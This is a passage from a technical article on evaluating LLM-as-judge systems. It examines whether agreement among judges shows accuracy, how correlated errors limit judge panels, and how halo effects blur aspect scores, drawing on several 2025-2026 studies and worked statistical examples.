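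More detailed instructions don't always have this effect. When Kucia and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 the full official level descriptions for the learners' essays, its average kappa over the six aspects fell from 0.32 to 0.24. Unlike those descriptions, Zhang and colleagues' guidelines had the advantage of being derived from the scores that people had given.

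## If judges agree with each other, are they right?

Many researchers check a judge against other judges instead of collecting human scores. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of magistrate-level legal tasks, four judges ranked the tested models in nearly the same order. Their Kendall's coefficient of concordance was 0.984 (0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones). The paper takes this as a sign that the judges respond to real differences in quality. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) cites an alpha of 0.867 among four judges as evidence that its scores are credible. For that paper, four people also rated how appropriate one judge's scores were.

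Developers train judges on similar text with similar methods, so judges may also agree because they share preferences and blind spots. For example, judges that all reward formal wording will agree on which answers are best, even if formality has little to do with quality.

### Why agreement alone can't settle the question

Suppose a judge's score is the sum of the text's quality, a bias that all judges share, and an error of the judge's own. If these parts are independent, the correlations are:

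judge with judge = [V(quality) + V(shared bias)] / V(total)

judge with quality = √[V(quality) / V(total)]

The first formula adds quality and shared bias together, so very different judges can produce the same result:

| | V(quality) | V(shared bias) | V(own error) | Judge with judge | Judge with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges without a shared bias | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Judges with a shared bias | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

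Several studies have found judges that agree more with each other than with people. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open models on counterspeech, meaning replies that argue against hateful posts. When the judges chose the more coherent of two replies, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.76 with each other, but at most 0.21 with the experts. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human scores on all seven datasets with graded scales. On chatbot replies from HelpSteer2, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and human scores.

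This gap doesn't prove that the judges share a bias, because errors in the human scores also lower agreement between judges and people without affecting agreement among the judges. In the counterspeech study, the researchers derived the experts' choices from their scores, and about half of the pairs came out as ties. Two judges that seldom declare a tie would differ from the experts on those pairs for that reason alone.

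In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three judges and three senior law students score machine-written reasoning about human-rights cases. Alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students, and the rank correlations between judges and students were only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. However, the students agreed so little that their scores are a very weak standard for comparison. If we treat 0.09 as the reliability of one student's scores, even error-free scores would correlate with them at only 0.30, according to the square-root formula from the second section.

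### Three correlations side by side

Researchers can separate a shared bias from human error by also measuring how well people agree with each other. If judges and people measure the same thing and their remaining errors are independent, the square-root formula predicts the third correlation from the other two:

judge with human = √(judge with judge × human with human)

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reports all three correlations for 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Tamil. Three people rated every answer. The five judges were DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok-4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Task quality covers requirements that a rater can check, while the researchers treat linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (invented content) as subjective. The last column applies the formula above.

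| Aspect | Judge with judge | Human with human | Judge with human | Expected if both measured the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.36 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.50 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agree with each other as well as people do, but their correlation with people is only 58% of the expected value. Human error can't explain the shortfall, because the formula already corrects for it. On task quality, the correlation is 83% of the expected value. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents recognize when not to act, also found that its judges both agreed with each other and were accurate. GPT-5.4's verdicts had kappas of 0.83 to 0.94 with those of two judges from other providers, and the three judges matched the human majority on 88% to 97%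 of the responses.

The figures from the Indian languages may not carry over to scores from 1 to 5, because the hallucinations aspect has a two-point scale and the other two aspects have three-point scales. Task quality is also the only aspect that can be checked, and one aspect can't establish a general rule. The gap between judge-judge and judge-human correlations varied by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu.

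A second dataset contains health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, scored by 14 judges on clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The average correlation was 0.180 between judges and 0.093 between judges and people. The data don't identify individual human raters, so we can't calculate the correlation between humans or tell how much of the gap comes from human error.

Even with all three correlations, a shortfall shows that judges and people measure different things, but not which group is right, because people can share a bias too. SummEval's crowd workers, for example, agreed with one another but not with the experts.

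Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, examined what the crowd workers agreed on. The choice of news article explained 11% to 16% of the variance in their mean scores, while the system that wrote the summary explained no more than expected by chance. The system explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' mean scores. Narayanan also tested six judges from the same model family, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The average correlation with the experts was 0.13 for the smallest judge and 0.55 for the largest, but no judge's average correlation with the crowd workers exceeded 0.06.

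### Correlations as angles

Mukherjee and colleagues also express correlations as angles, which helps to explain what happens when researchers average several judges. Subtract each scorer's mean from that scorer's scores, and treat the results as the coordinates of an arrow, with one coordinate for each text. The angle between two arrows then follows from the correlation:

cos(angle) = |r|

For example, a human gives three answers 1, 2 and 3, and a judge gives them 1, 3 and 2. After subtracting the mean of 2, the arrows are (−1, 0, 1) and (−1, 1, 0). Their correlation is 0.5, so the angle is 60°. An angle of 0° means that the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 90° means that they are unrelated. (The bars around r remove its sign, so perfectly opposite scores also give 0°.)

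For a single aspect, the angle contains no more information than the correlation, but it makes the effect of averaging the judges easier to picture. Their individual errors point in different directions, so they partly cancel in the average. A shared bias tilts every judge's arrow the same way, so averaging doesn't remove it.

To measure this, for each human rater, Mukherjee and colleagues compared both that rater and the judges with the mean of the other two raters. (With a similar baseline, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that even the best judges fell below a human rater on three software-engineering benchmarks.) The last column below gives the angle calculated for a scorer that captures exactly what the human raters have in common, without error.

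| Aspect | One judge | Mean of five judges | One human | Error-free scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 67.6° | 64.4° | 43.5° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 65.5° | 63.8° | 43.1° |
| Task quality | 60.7° | 51.2° | 56.4° | 36.7° |

Averaging the judges' scores helps on every aspect, and on task quality five judges together do better than one person. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of such judges would match one person on the two subjective aspects. Their conclusion assumes that, beyond five judges, the gain from each extra judge keeps shrinking by about the same factor, but the standard formula for averages implies that the gains shrink more slowly. That formula fits the measured hallucination angles to within half a degree, and it implies that eight judges would match one person on that aspect. On linguistic acceptability, it implies a limit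 of about 65° however many judges are added, which is slightly worse than one person.

The case for a shared bias doesn't depend on this extrapolation. By the standard formula, the judges' average would level off at about 60° on hallucinations as more judges were added. It would approach 43° if their errors were independent and they measured what people measure.

### Rewriting the clauses that divide the judges

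Judges may disagree because the rubric is ambiguous, and a clearer rubric might make them agree more with each other. In October 2026, *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether clarifying the rubric also makes judges agree more with people. The five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

An editor model, which never saw any human scores, first split each rubric into separate clauses. The judges then decided whether each text in a development set satisfied each clause. The editor rewrote the clauses they disagreed on most, using the judges' explanations and the texts that had divided them. Where possible, it added examples of texts that all five judges had passed or all five had failed.

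Han and Kim compared six versions of each rubric on new texts:

- the original rubric
- a published judging prompt
- a general rewrite of the original
- the original as a list of clauses
- the list with the most disputed clauses rewritten
- the list with an equal number of randomly chosen other clauses rewritten

The random-clause version is a control, because almost any edit that adds examples or context might make judges agree more. If rewriting random clauses had raised agreement as much, the gain would not have come from resolving the disputed ones.

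The table shows how the version with rewritten disputed clauses compared with the original and with the control. Agreement with people is Kendall's tau for SummEval, Spearman's correlation for the dialogue replies in USR Topical-Chat, and macro F1 for HealthBench. (Macro F1 measures how well the judges identify both the answers that meet a criterion and those that don't.)

| Dataset | Alpha among judges, against original | Alpha among judges, against control | Agreement with people, against original |
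|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR Topical-Chat | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

Han and Kim decided in advance to count a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Only the change on SummEval met this standard. Alpha rose there from 0.577 to 0.646, compared with 0.572 for the control, so the choice of clauses mattered. Agreement with the experts did not detectably change. The confidence interval for that change runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so the data are compatible with a small improvement or a small loss.

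Judges can come to agree with each other without getting closer to human raters. Suppose the rubric about autumn leaves from the first section doesn't say whether irrelevant facts count as detail. Some judges give answer C, with its Vermont travel tips, a 4 for detail, and others give it a 1. An editor can settle the dispute by counting irrelevant facts or by excluding them. Either rule makes the judges agree more, but only one matches what the human raters had in mind. An editor can't tell which from the judges' disagreement, but could find out from a few human scores for the disputed cases.

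The null results on the other datasets are weaker evidence. On HealthBench, the editor rewrote only 5 of 34 criteria. Those 5 applied to 15% of the test items, so even a large effect on those items would barely change the total. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the disputed clauses than after rewriting random ones, but no difference was clearly distinguishable from zero.

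### Edits that should change the score

Researchers can also look for blind spots directly by changing a text and checking whether the judgment changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with sentences that make scientific claims. Some edits changed only the formatting, clause order or level of formality. Others made the sentence claim more than its evidence supports, either by widening the claim's scope, for example from one basin to all basins, or by strengthening it, for example by deleting "may".

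A language model wrote the edits, and three annotators compared each edited sentence with the original, without knowing which was which, to decide whether the meaning had changed. The researchers kept an edit only if most of the annotators confirmed its intended effect. Seven judges then graded the sentences. For each judge, the researchers chose a cutoff for turning grades into verdicts so that at least 90% of the verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits.

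At these cutoffs, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits on average, but it changed after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the meaning. The verdict changed after 38.3% of the edits that widened a claim's scope, 26.2% of those that made a claim stronger, and 21.0% of those that removed a cautious word such as "may".

Suppose several judges all give the same verdict to the cautious and the overconfident version of an answer. They agree perfectly, but each is wrong about at least one version. Running them again, or adding judges that make the same mistake, would not reveal the error.

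The 31.9% figure depends partly on the strict cutoffs. A looser cutoff would catch more changes of meaning but also flag more harmless edits. Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models, and the best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56.1% of the changes. The test covers only whether a claim goes beyond its evidence, so it can't show how scores respond to changes in relevance or clarity. A developer could test those aspects with similar edits, for example by deleting the only sentence that answers the question and checking whether the relevance score falls.

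### Judges from one provider and from several

Developers often combine judges from different companies, hoping they will make different mistakes. Han and Kim compared the three Claude judges with three small judges from different providers. The Claude judges agreed with each other more on every dataset, with an average weighted kappa of 0.707 against 0.578 on SummEval, 0.704 against 0.635 on USR Topical-Chat, and 0.410 against 0.378 on HealthBench. But the groups also differ in model size, and Claude Haiku 4.5 belongs to both, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the provider.

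Agreement is also a poor measure of shared mistakes, because two accurate judges agree by being right. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) therefore correlated the judges' errors. Each judge chose the better of two responses, and the researchers recorded 1 for a wrong choice and 0 for a right one. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences, the average error correlation was 0.40 among three Gemini models and 0.42 among leading models from different providers. Using judges from different companies therefore gave no visible protection against shared errors.

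The difference in ability mattered much more. The average error correlation between a leading model and a small open model was only 0.07. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56. The average correlation between leading models was almost unchanged after adjusting for how difficult each pair was for the small models, so hard pairs alone probably don't explain the shared errors. The researchers don't identify the cause.

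Mukherjee and colleagues also found little sign that judges from the same family are especially similar to each other. Among 14 judges of the health advice, the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. The most similar pair was a Qwen model and GPT-4o.

Even a judge with a different design can make the same errors as language-model judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted score and writes no text. The researchers compared 84 of Jev's most confident errors with the scores that three language-model judges had given the same items. The judges had given the same wrong score as Jev in 96.0% of cases, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Some of these errors may be defensible scores, because the human raters had disagreed on most of the items that had several raters.

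### When a panel of judges helps

The case for using a panel of judges rests on independent errors. Suppose each judge's errors have a variance of σ², and the errors of any two judges correlate at ρ. The mean of k judges then has this error variance:

V(mean error) = σ² × [1 + (k − 1) × ρ] / k

With an error variance of σ² = 1, a judge's score is typically off by about one point. Averaging the scores of five judges with independent errors reduces the variance to 1/5, or 0.20. If the errors correlate at 0.6, averaging reduces it only to (1 + 4 × 0.6)/5, or 0.68. The table also gives the standard deviation, the typical size of the error in points.

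| Judges | Variance at ρ = 0 | Typical error | Variance at ρ = 0.6 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Averaging the scores of five judges cuts the typical error by more than half if their errors are independent, but by less than a fifth if their errors are strongly correlated. Averaging doesn't reduce a constant error, so if every judge scores half a point too high, the average is also half a point too high.

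The same formula gives an effective number of judges, k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ], which is the number of independent judges whose mean would have the same error variance. For five judges with a correlation of 0.6, it is 1.5. Hossain and colleagues calculated an effective number of 3.5 for ten judges built from five small models, each with two prompts. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

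Kohli's results also show how often the nine-judge panel matched the majority view of 100 human annotators. The panel's majority verdict matched it on 72.0% of all items, and on 90.9% of the items where all nine judges agreed. Agreement is therefore evidence of correctness, but if the judges' errors had been independent, more than 99.9% of the unanimous verdicts would have been right.

Whether a panel is an improvement depends on which single judge it is compared with, and in these studies it did not clearly beat the best one. The best single judge in Kohli's study scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel, and on two similar tasks the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. In *AgentAbstain*, the majority of three judges matched people on 94.6% of the responses, compared with 97.1% for the best judge alone. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025),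 the figures were 69.2% for the majority and 75.3% for the best judge, though with only 100 samples the difference may be due to chance. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested graded scores, and the median of several judges never clearly beat the most accurate one.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to panels, because the researchers used human labels to identify the best judge. A developer without such labels may pick a poor one. The average judge in Kohli's study was right on 67.5% of the items, so the panel was 4.5 percentage points better than a judge picked at random. Verga and colleagues had earlier reported a result in favour of panels, which Kohli attributes to their comparing panels with the average judge. A panel is therefore a reasonable safeguard for a developer who can't yet tell which judge is best, but a developer with enough human scores to find the best judge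 may do as well with that judge alone.

A panel whose errors are less correlated isn't always more accurate. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, which raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority verdict from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a majority verdict that was right on 93.3% of the pairs, with an effective number of only 1.4.

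## Do judges score each aspect separately or give one overall impression?

When each judge's scores for relevance, detail and clarity repeat a single impression of the answer, known as a halo effect, a developer can't tell from them what to fix, even if several judges agree on which answers are good. A halo effect makes the aspect scores highly correlated, but high correlations don't prove that there is one. A capable chatbot usually writes answers that are more relevant, more detailed and clearer than a weak chatbot's, so the scores would rise and fall together even if a judge rated each aspect in isolation.

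The same overlap can make a judge look better at scoring aspects than it is. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) asked three language models for a single overall score on each of 140 English essays, almost all by learners. These scores correlated strongly with human scores for complexity, logicality and willingness to communicate. A judge can therefore match human aspect scores fairly well even if its scores don't depend on how the aspects are defined.

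### One judge's scores on their own

Suppose a judge scores many answers on relevance, detail and clarity, and the scores for every pair of aspects correlate at 0.80. Two common statistics summarize raw correlations like these.

Cronbach's alpha, which is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha, measures how much a set of items rise and fall together. Its standardized form uses the second section's formula for the reliability of the mean of k scorers, with items in place of scorers and their average correlation in place of the ICC.

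For three aspects with an average correlation of 0.80, Cronbach's alpha is 3 × 0.80 / (1 + 2 × 0.80), or 0.92. Questionnaire designers want a high alpha because all their questions should measure the same thing. When the aspects should differ, a high alpha is a warning that the judge may be giving one overall impression. Alpha also rises with the number of items, so ten aspects that correlate at only 0.30 have an alpha of 0.81.

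Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that could have produced the correlations. Each aspect has a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly the two are related. In the example, one factor with a loading of 0.89 for every aspect is enough, because 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.80.

Both statistics are calculated only from the correlations within one judge's scores, so neither can show whether the common factor is the real quality of the answers or the judge's impression of them. Separating the two requires a second scorer.

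### Two judges and three aspects

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations in a table they called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Here the aspects are the traits and the judges are the methods. In this invented example, the diagonal shows how closely each judge's scores match its scores on a repeat run, and bold type marks correlations between different judges' scores for the same aspect.

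| | Judge 1 relevance | Judge 1 detail | Judge 1 clarity | Judge 2 relevance | Judge 2 detail | Judge 2 clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 relevance | 0.90 | | | | | |
| Judge 1 detail | 0.80 | 0.90 | | | | |
| Judge 1 clarity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | | | |
| Judge 2 relevance | **0.60** | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 | | |
| Judge 2 detail | 0.55 | **0.60** | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.90 | |
| Judge 2 clarity | 0.55 | 0.55 | **0.60** | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

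*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which uses the method to test ergonomic assessments, lists Campbell and Fiske's conditions. The values on the diagonal should be the highest in the table, and for the judges' scores they are. Different judges' scores for the same aspect should correlate more than their scores for different aspects. They do, but only slightly (0.60 against 0.55). Different judges' scores for the same aspect should also correlate more than one judge's scores for different aspects, but they correlate less (0.60 against 0.80).

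The gap between 0.80 and 0.55 is the sign of halo. Both figures describe different aspects of the same answers, but the first comes from one judge and the second from two. If relevance and detail correlated only because good answers have both, a change of judge would make no difference. Treating each score as a sum of independent parts, as in the previous section, gives the size of each part:

| Part of a score's variance | Share | Calculation |
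|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, on which the judges agree | 0.55 | Different aspects, different judges |
| The particular aspect, on which the judges agree | 0.05 | 0.60 − 0.55 |
| One judge's own impression of the answer | 0.25 | 0.80 − 0.55 |
| Everything else, including random error | 0.15 | 1 − 0.85 |

Only 5% of the variance in these detail scores is both specific to detail and shared by the two judges. A developer checking whether an answer's detail is worse than its relevance needs the difference between the two scores, and the judges' correlation on that difference is only 0.05/0.20, or 0.25.

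The 0.55 may also include halo, because the method counts any bias the judges share as quality. Replacing the second judge with a human scorer would expose a bias that only language models have.

Residual halo applies the same idea to any number of scorers. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, estimates it with a many-facet Rasch model, which predicts each score from the overall quality of the text, the severity of the scorer and the difficulty of the aspect. With p(k) for the probability of score k:

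ln[p(k) / p(k − 1)] = quality − severity − aspect difficulty − difficulty of the step to k

The last term is included because moving from a 4 to a 5 may be harder than moving from a 2 to a 3. The residuals are the actual scores minus the predicted ones. If the model predicts 3.4, 3.1 and 3.8 for one answer and the judge gives 4, 4 and 5, all three residuals are positive. If the judge's residuals for other answers also tend to be all positive or all negative, they correlate across aspects, and their average correlation is the residual halo. In the invented table, removing overall quality leaves a variance of 0.45, of which 0.25 comes from the judge's own impression, so the residual halo is 0.25/0.45, or 0.56. The raw correlation of 0.80 overstates the halo because it includes the effect of overall quality.

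### Five aspects on Arena-Hard Auto

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) contains the most striking report of separate scores collapsing into one overall impression. The researchers tested four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from users of a chatbot comparison site. In a single call, the judge compared a model's answer with a baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. Each verdict was one of five levels, from much better to much worse, which the researchers converted to scores from 1 to 5. In the prompt, they instructed the judge not to mix criteria.

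In the first setting, the rank correlation between aspects, averaged over the judges, was above 0.93 for most pairs. That is very high for a rubric that includes both completeness and conciseness, which often conflict.

How to interpret these correlations depends on whether they were calculated across single answers or across the models' average scores, which the paper doesn't specify. In a hypothetical example, differences between models account for 20% of the variance in each aspect's scores, and two aspects correlate at 0.95 across models but at only 0.30 across answers by the same model. Across all single answers, the correlation is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.30, or 0.43. Across the models' averages over 500 questions, it is 0.94, because averaging removes nearly all the variation between answers by the same model.

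The 12 models in that setting also ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. Even a judge that scored every aspect perfectly would probably rank OPT-125M near the bottom on most of them. The baseline adds to the overlap between aspect scores, since all five scores for an answer depend on the same baseline answer and go up if it is poor.

Feuer and colleagues also tested how well the aspect scores explain the overall verdict. For each judge, they fitted a weighted sum of the five scores and a second formula that added squares and products of those scores, then used whichever fit better. When the software failed to extract an aspect score from the judge's output, the researchers entered "no preference". The last column below shows how often this happened, as a range where there were several settings.

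| Judge | Variance in overall verdicts that aspect scores explain | Aspect scores not extracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55% | 8% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 48% | 1–3% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 39–40% | 1–5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 29% | 8–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 10–13% | 13–21% |

Artificial ties from missing scores probably lower the figures for DeepSeek-R1, but they can't explain the figures for QwQ-32B, which rarely had missing scores. The prompt also told judges to weight the aspects to suit each question, so no single formula should reproduce every verdict.

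But the weights could matter only if the aspect scores differed. If the five scores for individual answers correlated above 0.93, almost any weighting would lead to the same verdict, and a formula should predict it well. The formula's poor fit therefore suggests that the high correlations describe the models' average scores, or that many overall verdicts depend on random error or on qualities outside the rubric. A simple halo effect would also have produced a good fit, because a judge that repeated one impression six times would give overall verdicts that match its aspect scores.

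Another result supports the first explanation. Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, which come from chess and give each model one number. After this conversion, the aspects explained 99.8% of the variance in the overall ratings. They conclude that the conversion hides the uncertainty in the underlying verdicts. The fit is also near-perfect partly because a formula with five weights can closely match the ratings of a dozen models.

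### What Cronbach's alpha says about a judge

Feuer and colleagues combine three statistics into an index of how well a benchmark fits its rubric. The first is the cross-loading ratio, an aspect's loading on its own factor divided by its largest loading on any other. The second compares correlations between questions scored on different aspects with correlations between questions scored on the same aspect. The third is Cronbach's alpha, calculated within each aspect with the questions as the items, so here a high value counts in the benchmark's favour.

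Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, argues that a coefficient such as Cronbach's alpha depends as much on the answers as on the judge, so it shouldn't be read as a property of the judge. Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten facts it might contain. Zhu chose which facts went into each answer, so the correct verdicts were known without error. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked the answers and produced a complete set of verdicts for 180 of them. KR-20, the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones.

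The judge was right on more than 95% of the facts, but the first figure alone could make it look unreliable. A perfect judge would have received the same figure. In simulations that held the judge's error rate constant, Zhu raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers vary more in quality.

A judge's mistakes can raise the coefficient. It would have averaged 0.470 if the errors had been random, but they clustered within particular answers and questions, and errors that recur within an answer look like real differences between answers. Halo has the same effect when the items are aspects, because a judge that scores an answer too high on three aspects for the same reason gives scores that agree with each other but are wrong.

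Zhu acknowledges that Feuer and colleagues compared all four judges on the same benchmark, so differences in questions and answers don't affect the comparison. But Cronbach's alpha still may not rank the judges by accuracy. A high alpha is also nearly automatic on this benchmark because it has so many questions. By the formula, 500 questions with an average correlation of only 0.10 have an alpha of 0.98.

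### Four aspects on SummEval

Haldar and colleagues found much more separation between aspects. They took the SummEval scores described earlier and calculated Krippendorff's alpha between each pair of aspects, as if the two aspects were two people scoring the same summaries. A high value means a scorer gives both aspects similar scores. The last column shows the average absolute value of the alphas.

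| Scorer | Mean alpha over the six pairs | Mean size, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (median of three) | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Crowd workers (median of five) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

On this measure, the judges separate the aspects about as sharply as the experts do and far more sharply than the crowd workers. Haldar and colleagues add that the judges group the aspects differently. The experts gave similar scores for coherence and relevance (alpha 0.52) and for consistency and fluency (0.43), while alpha was slightly negative for the other four pairs. Gemma 3 scored coherence and fluency most alike (0.53) and had its lowest alpha for consistency and fluency (−0.42). Qwen 3.5 scored consistency differently from the other three aspects, whose scores were weakly related to one another.

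But alpha also falls when two sets of scores have different averages, as it did with the judges' fluency scores earlier, and this may account for much of the pattern. The experts gave most summaries very high scores for consistency and fluency but not for coherence and relevance, and they seem to group the aspects into those same two pairs. Gemma 3 also gave high scores for consistency but much lower ones for fluency, which would produce a negative alpha however it ranked the summaries. The crowd workers' most common score was 4 on every aspect, so differences in average did little to lower their alphas. The comparison therefore shows that the judges use different parts of the scale for different aspects, but it is weak evidence that they can recognize a summary that is strong on one aspect and weak on another. Correlations between the aspects would be a better test, because they ignore the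 averages.

An earlier study, *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), used correlations and got the opposite result with an older judge, GPT-3.5. On SummEval, GPT-3.5's scores for most aspects correlated with each other much more than the experts' scores did. For some aspects, its scores correlated more strongly with the human scores for a different aspect than with those for the same one, which violates Campbell and Fiske's conditions. The two studies used different judges and different statistics, so comparing them can't show whether newer judges are better at keeping aspects apart.

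Haldar and colleagues also checked whether different aspects involve different internal features in the judges. For each aspect, they selected features that were unusually active on summaries the experts had rated high or low. They repeated the selection on each half of the training summaries and measured the overlap, meaning the share of the smaller set that also appears in the larger one. For the same aspect, the overlap between halves averaged 0.86 for Gemma 3 and 0.83 for Qwen 3.5. For different aspects, it was 0.62 for Gemma 3 and 0.40 for Qwen 3.5.

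They conclude that the judges represent the aspects separately. The comparison rules out sampling noise, but both the prompt and the expert ratings differ between aspects. Even if a judge's activations were identical under all four prompts, selecting features with the coherence ratings would give a different set than selecting them with the fluency ratings. Using the fluency ratings to select features from activations recorded under the coherence prompt would show how much the prompt contributes. The overlap in features also doesn't predict which scores move together. In Gemma 3, coherence and relevance share the most features, but coherence and fluency have the most similar scores.

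### Damage to one aspect at a time

A text's qualities are naturally correlated, but researchers can avoid this problem by damaging a text in one respect and checking which scores fall. Hu and colleagues did this with 1,000 texts and 18 kinds of damage, using GPT-4 to introduce the damage based on examples written by hand. For a sample of the texts, 40 annotators judged which aspects each kind of damage should affect. When given detailed definitions, the annotators agreed with the researchers' expectations in 94.4% of cases.

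The table shows how many points GPT-3.5's average scores fell on four aspects. Bold type marks the aspect that the researchers meant to damage.

| Damage | Non-contradiction | Grammaticality | Coherence | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that conflict with the source | **3.68** | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1.22 | **3.65** | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| Sentences in a different order | 0.14 | 0.17 | **0.15** | 0.06 |

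In one example, the source says that a man should buy a Samsung tablet, and the damaged summary says that he should avoid Samsung at all costs. The sentence is still grammatical, but such contradictions lowered the grammaticality score three quarters as much as they lowered the non-contradiction score. A real correlation between the qualities of good texts can't explain this, so it is better evidence of a halo effect than any correlation in the other studies. Spelling mistakes also lowered the scores for unrelated aspects, but by less.

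In the last row, reordering the sentences hardly changed any score, even the one for coherence. This is a different fault, because a judge can fail to measure an aspect even when the other aspects don't affect its score.

GPT-4 detected deliberate damage to the text better than GPT-3.5 did, but grammatical errors and contradictions lowered its scores for unrelated aspects even more than they lowered GPT-3.5's. Both models date from 2023 or earlier, so these results may not apply to current judges.

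### Judges and trained raters on the same essays

Human raters show halo too, so a developer choosing between them and a judge needs to know which has more. To compare them, Sunkavalli tested 12 judges, including several versions of Claude, Llama and Amazon's Nova. The judges scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on five competencies, giving all five scores in one call. The raw correlations between competencies averaged 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge, while residual halo ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, with a mean of 0.26.

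Sunkavalli compared the judges with trained human raters from ASAP, a collection of English-language school essays. The raters' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on essay set 7, 0.26 on set 8, and 0.15 when pooled. Sunkavalli had decided in advance to look for a difference of more than 0.10, and the judges exceeded that margin by 0.016.

This comparison mixes two languages and two rubrics. In a follow-up check, 11 of the judges therefore scored sets 7 and 8 on the traits that the human raters had used, and Sunkavalli fitted one model to all the scorers of each set. The result reversed:

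| Essays | Residual halo of the judges | Median judge | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge had more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. But the humans' residual halo rose from at most 0.26 to at least 0.36 even though their scores hadn't changed. Sunkavalli concludes that these figures depend strongly on which scorers are included in the model, and regards the question as unresolved.

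The likely reason is that residual halo is measured as a departure from each essay's estimated quality, and that estimate comes from the scorers themselves. In the check, 11 of the 13 scorers were language models, so the estimate mostly reflects what the judges agree on. If a human scores an essay higher than the judges do on every trait, the method counts that as halo, even if the human considered each trait separately. Any halo that the judges share becomes part of the estimate, so the method misses it. The first comparison probably had the reverse problem, because the quality estimates for the ASAP essays came only from the human raters and so included part of each rater's own impression. A fairer test would estimate quality from a separate group of human raters and compare a judge and a new human with that estimate.

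### Strengths and weaknesses within one text

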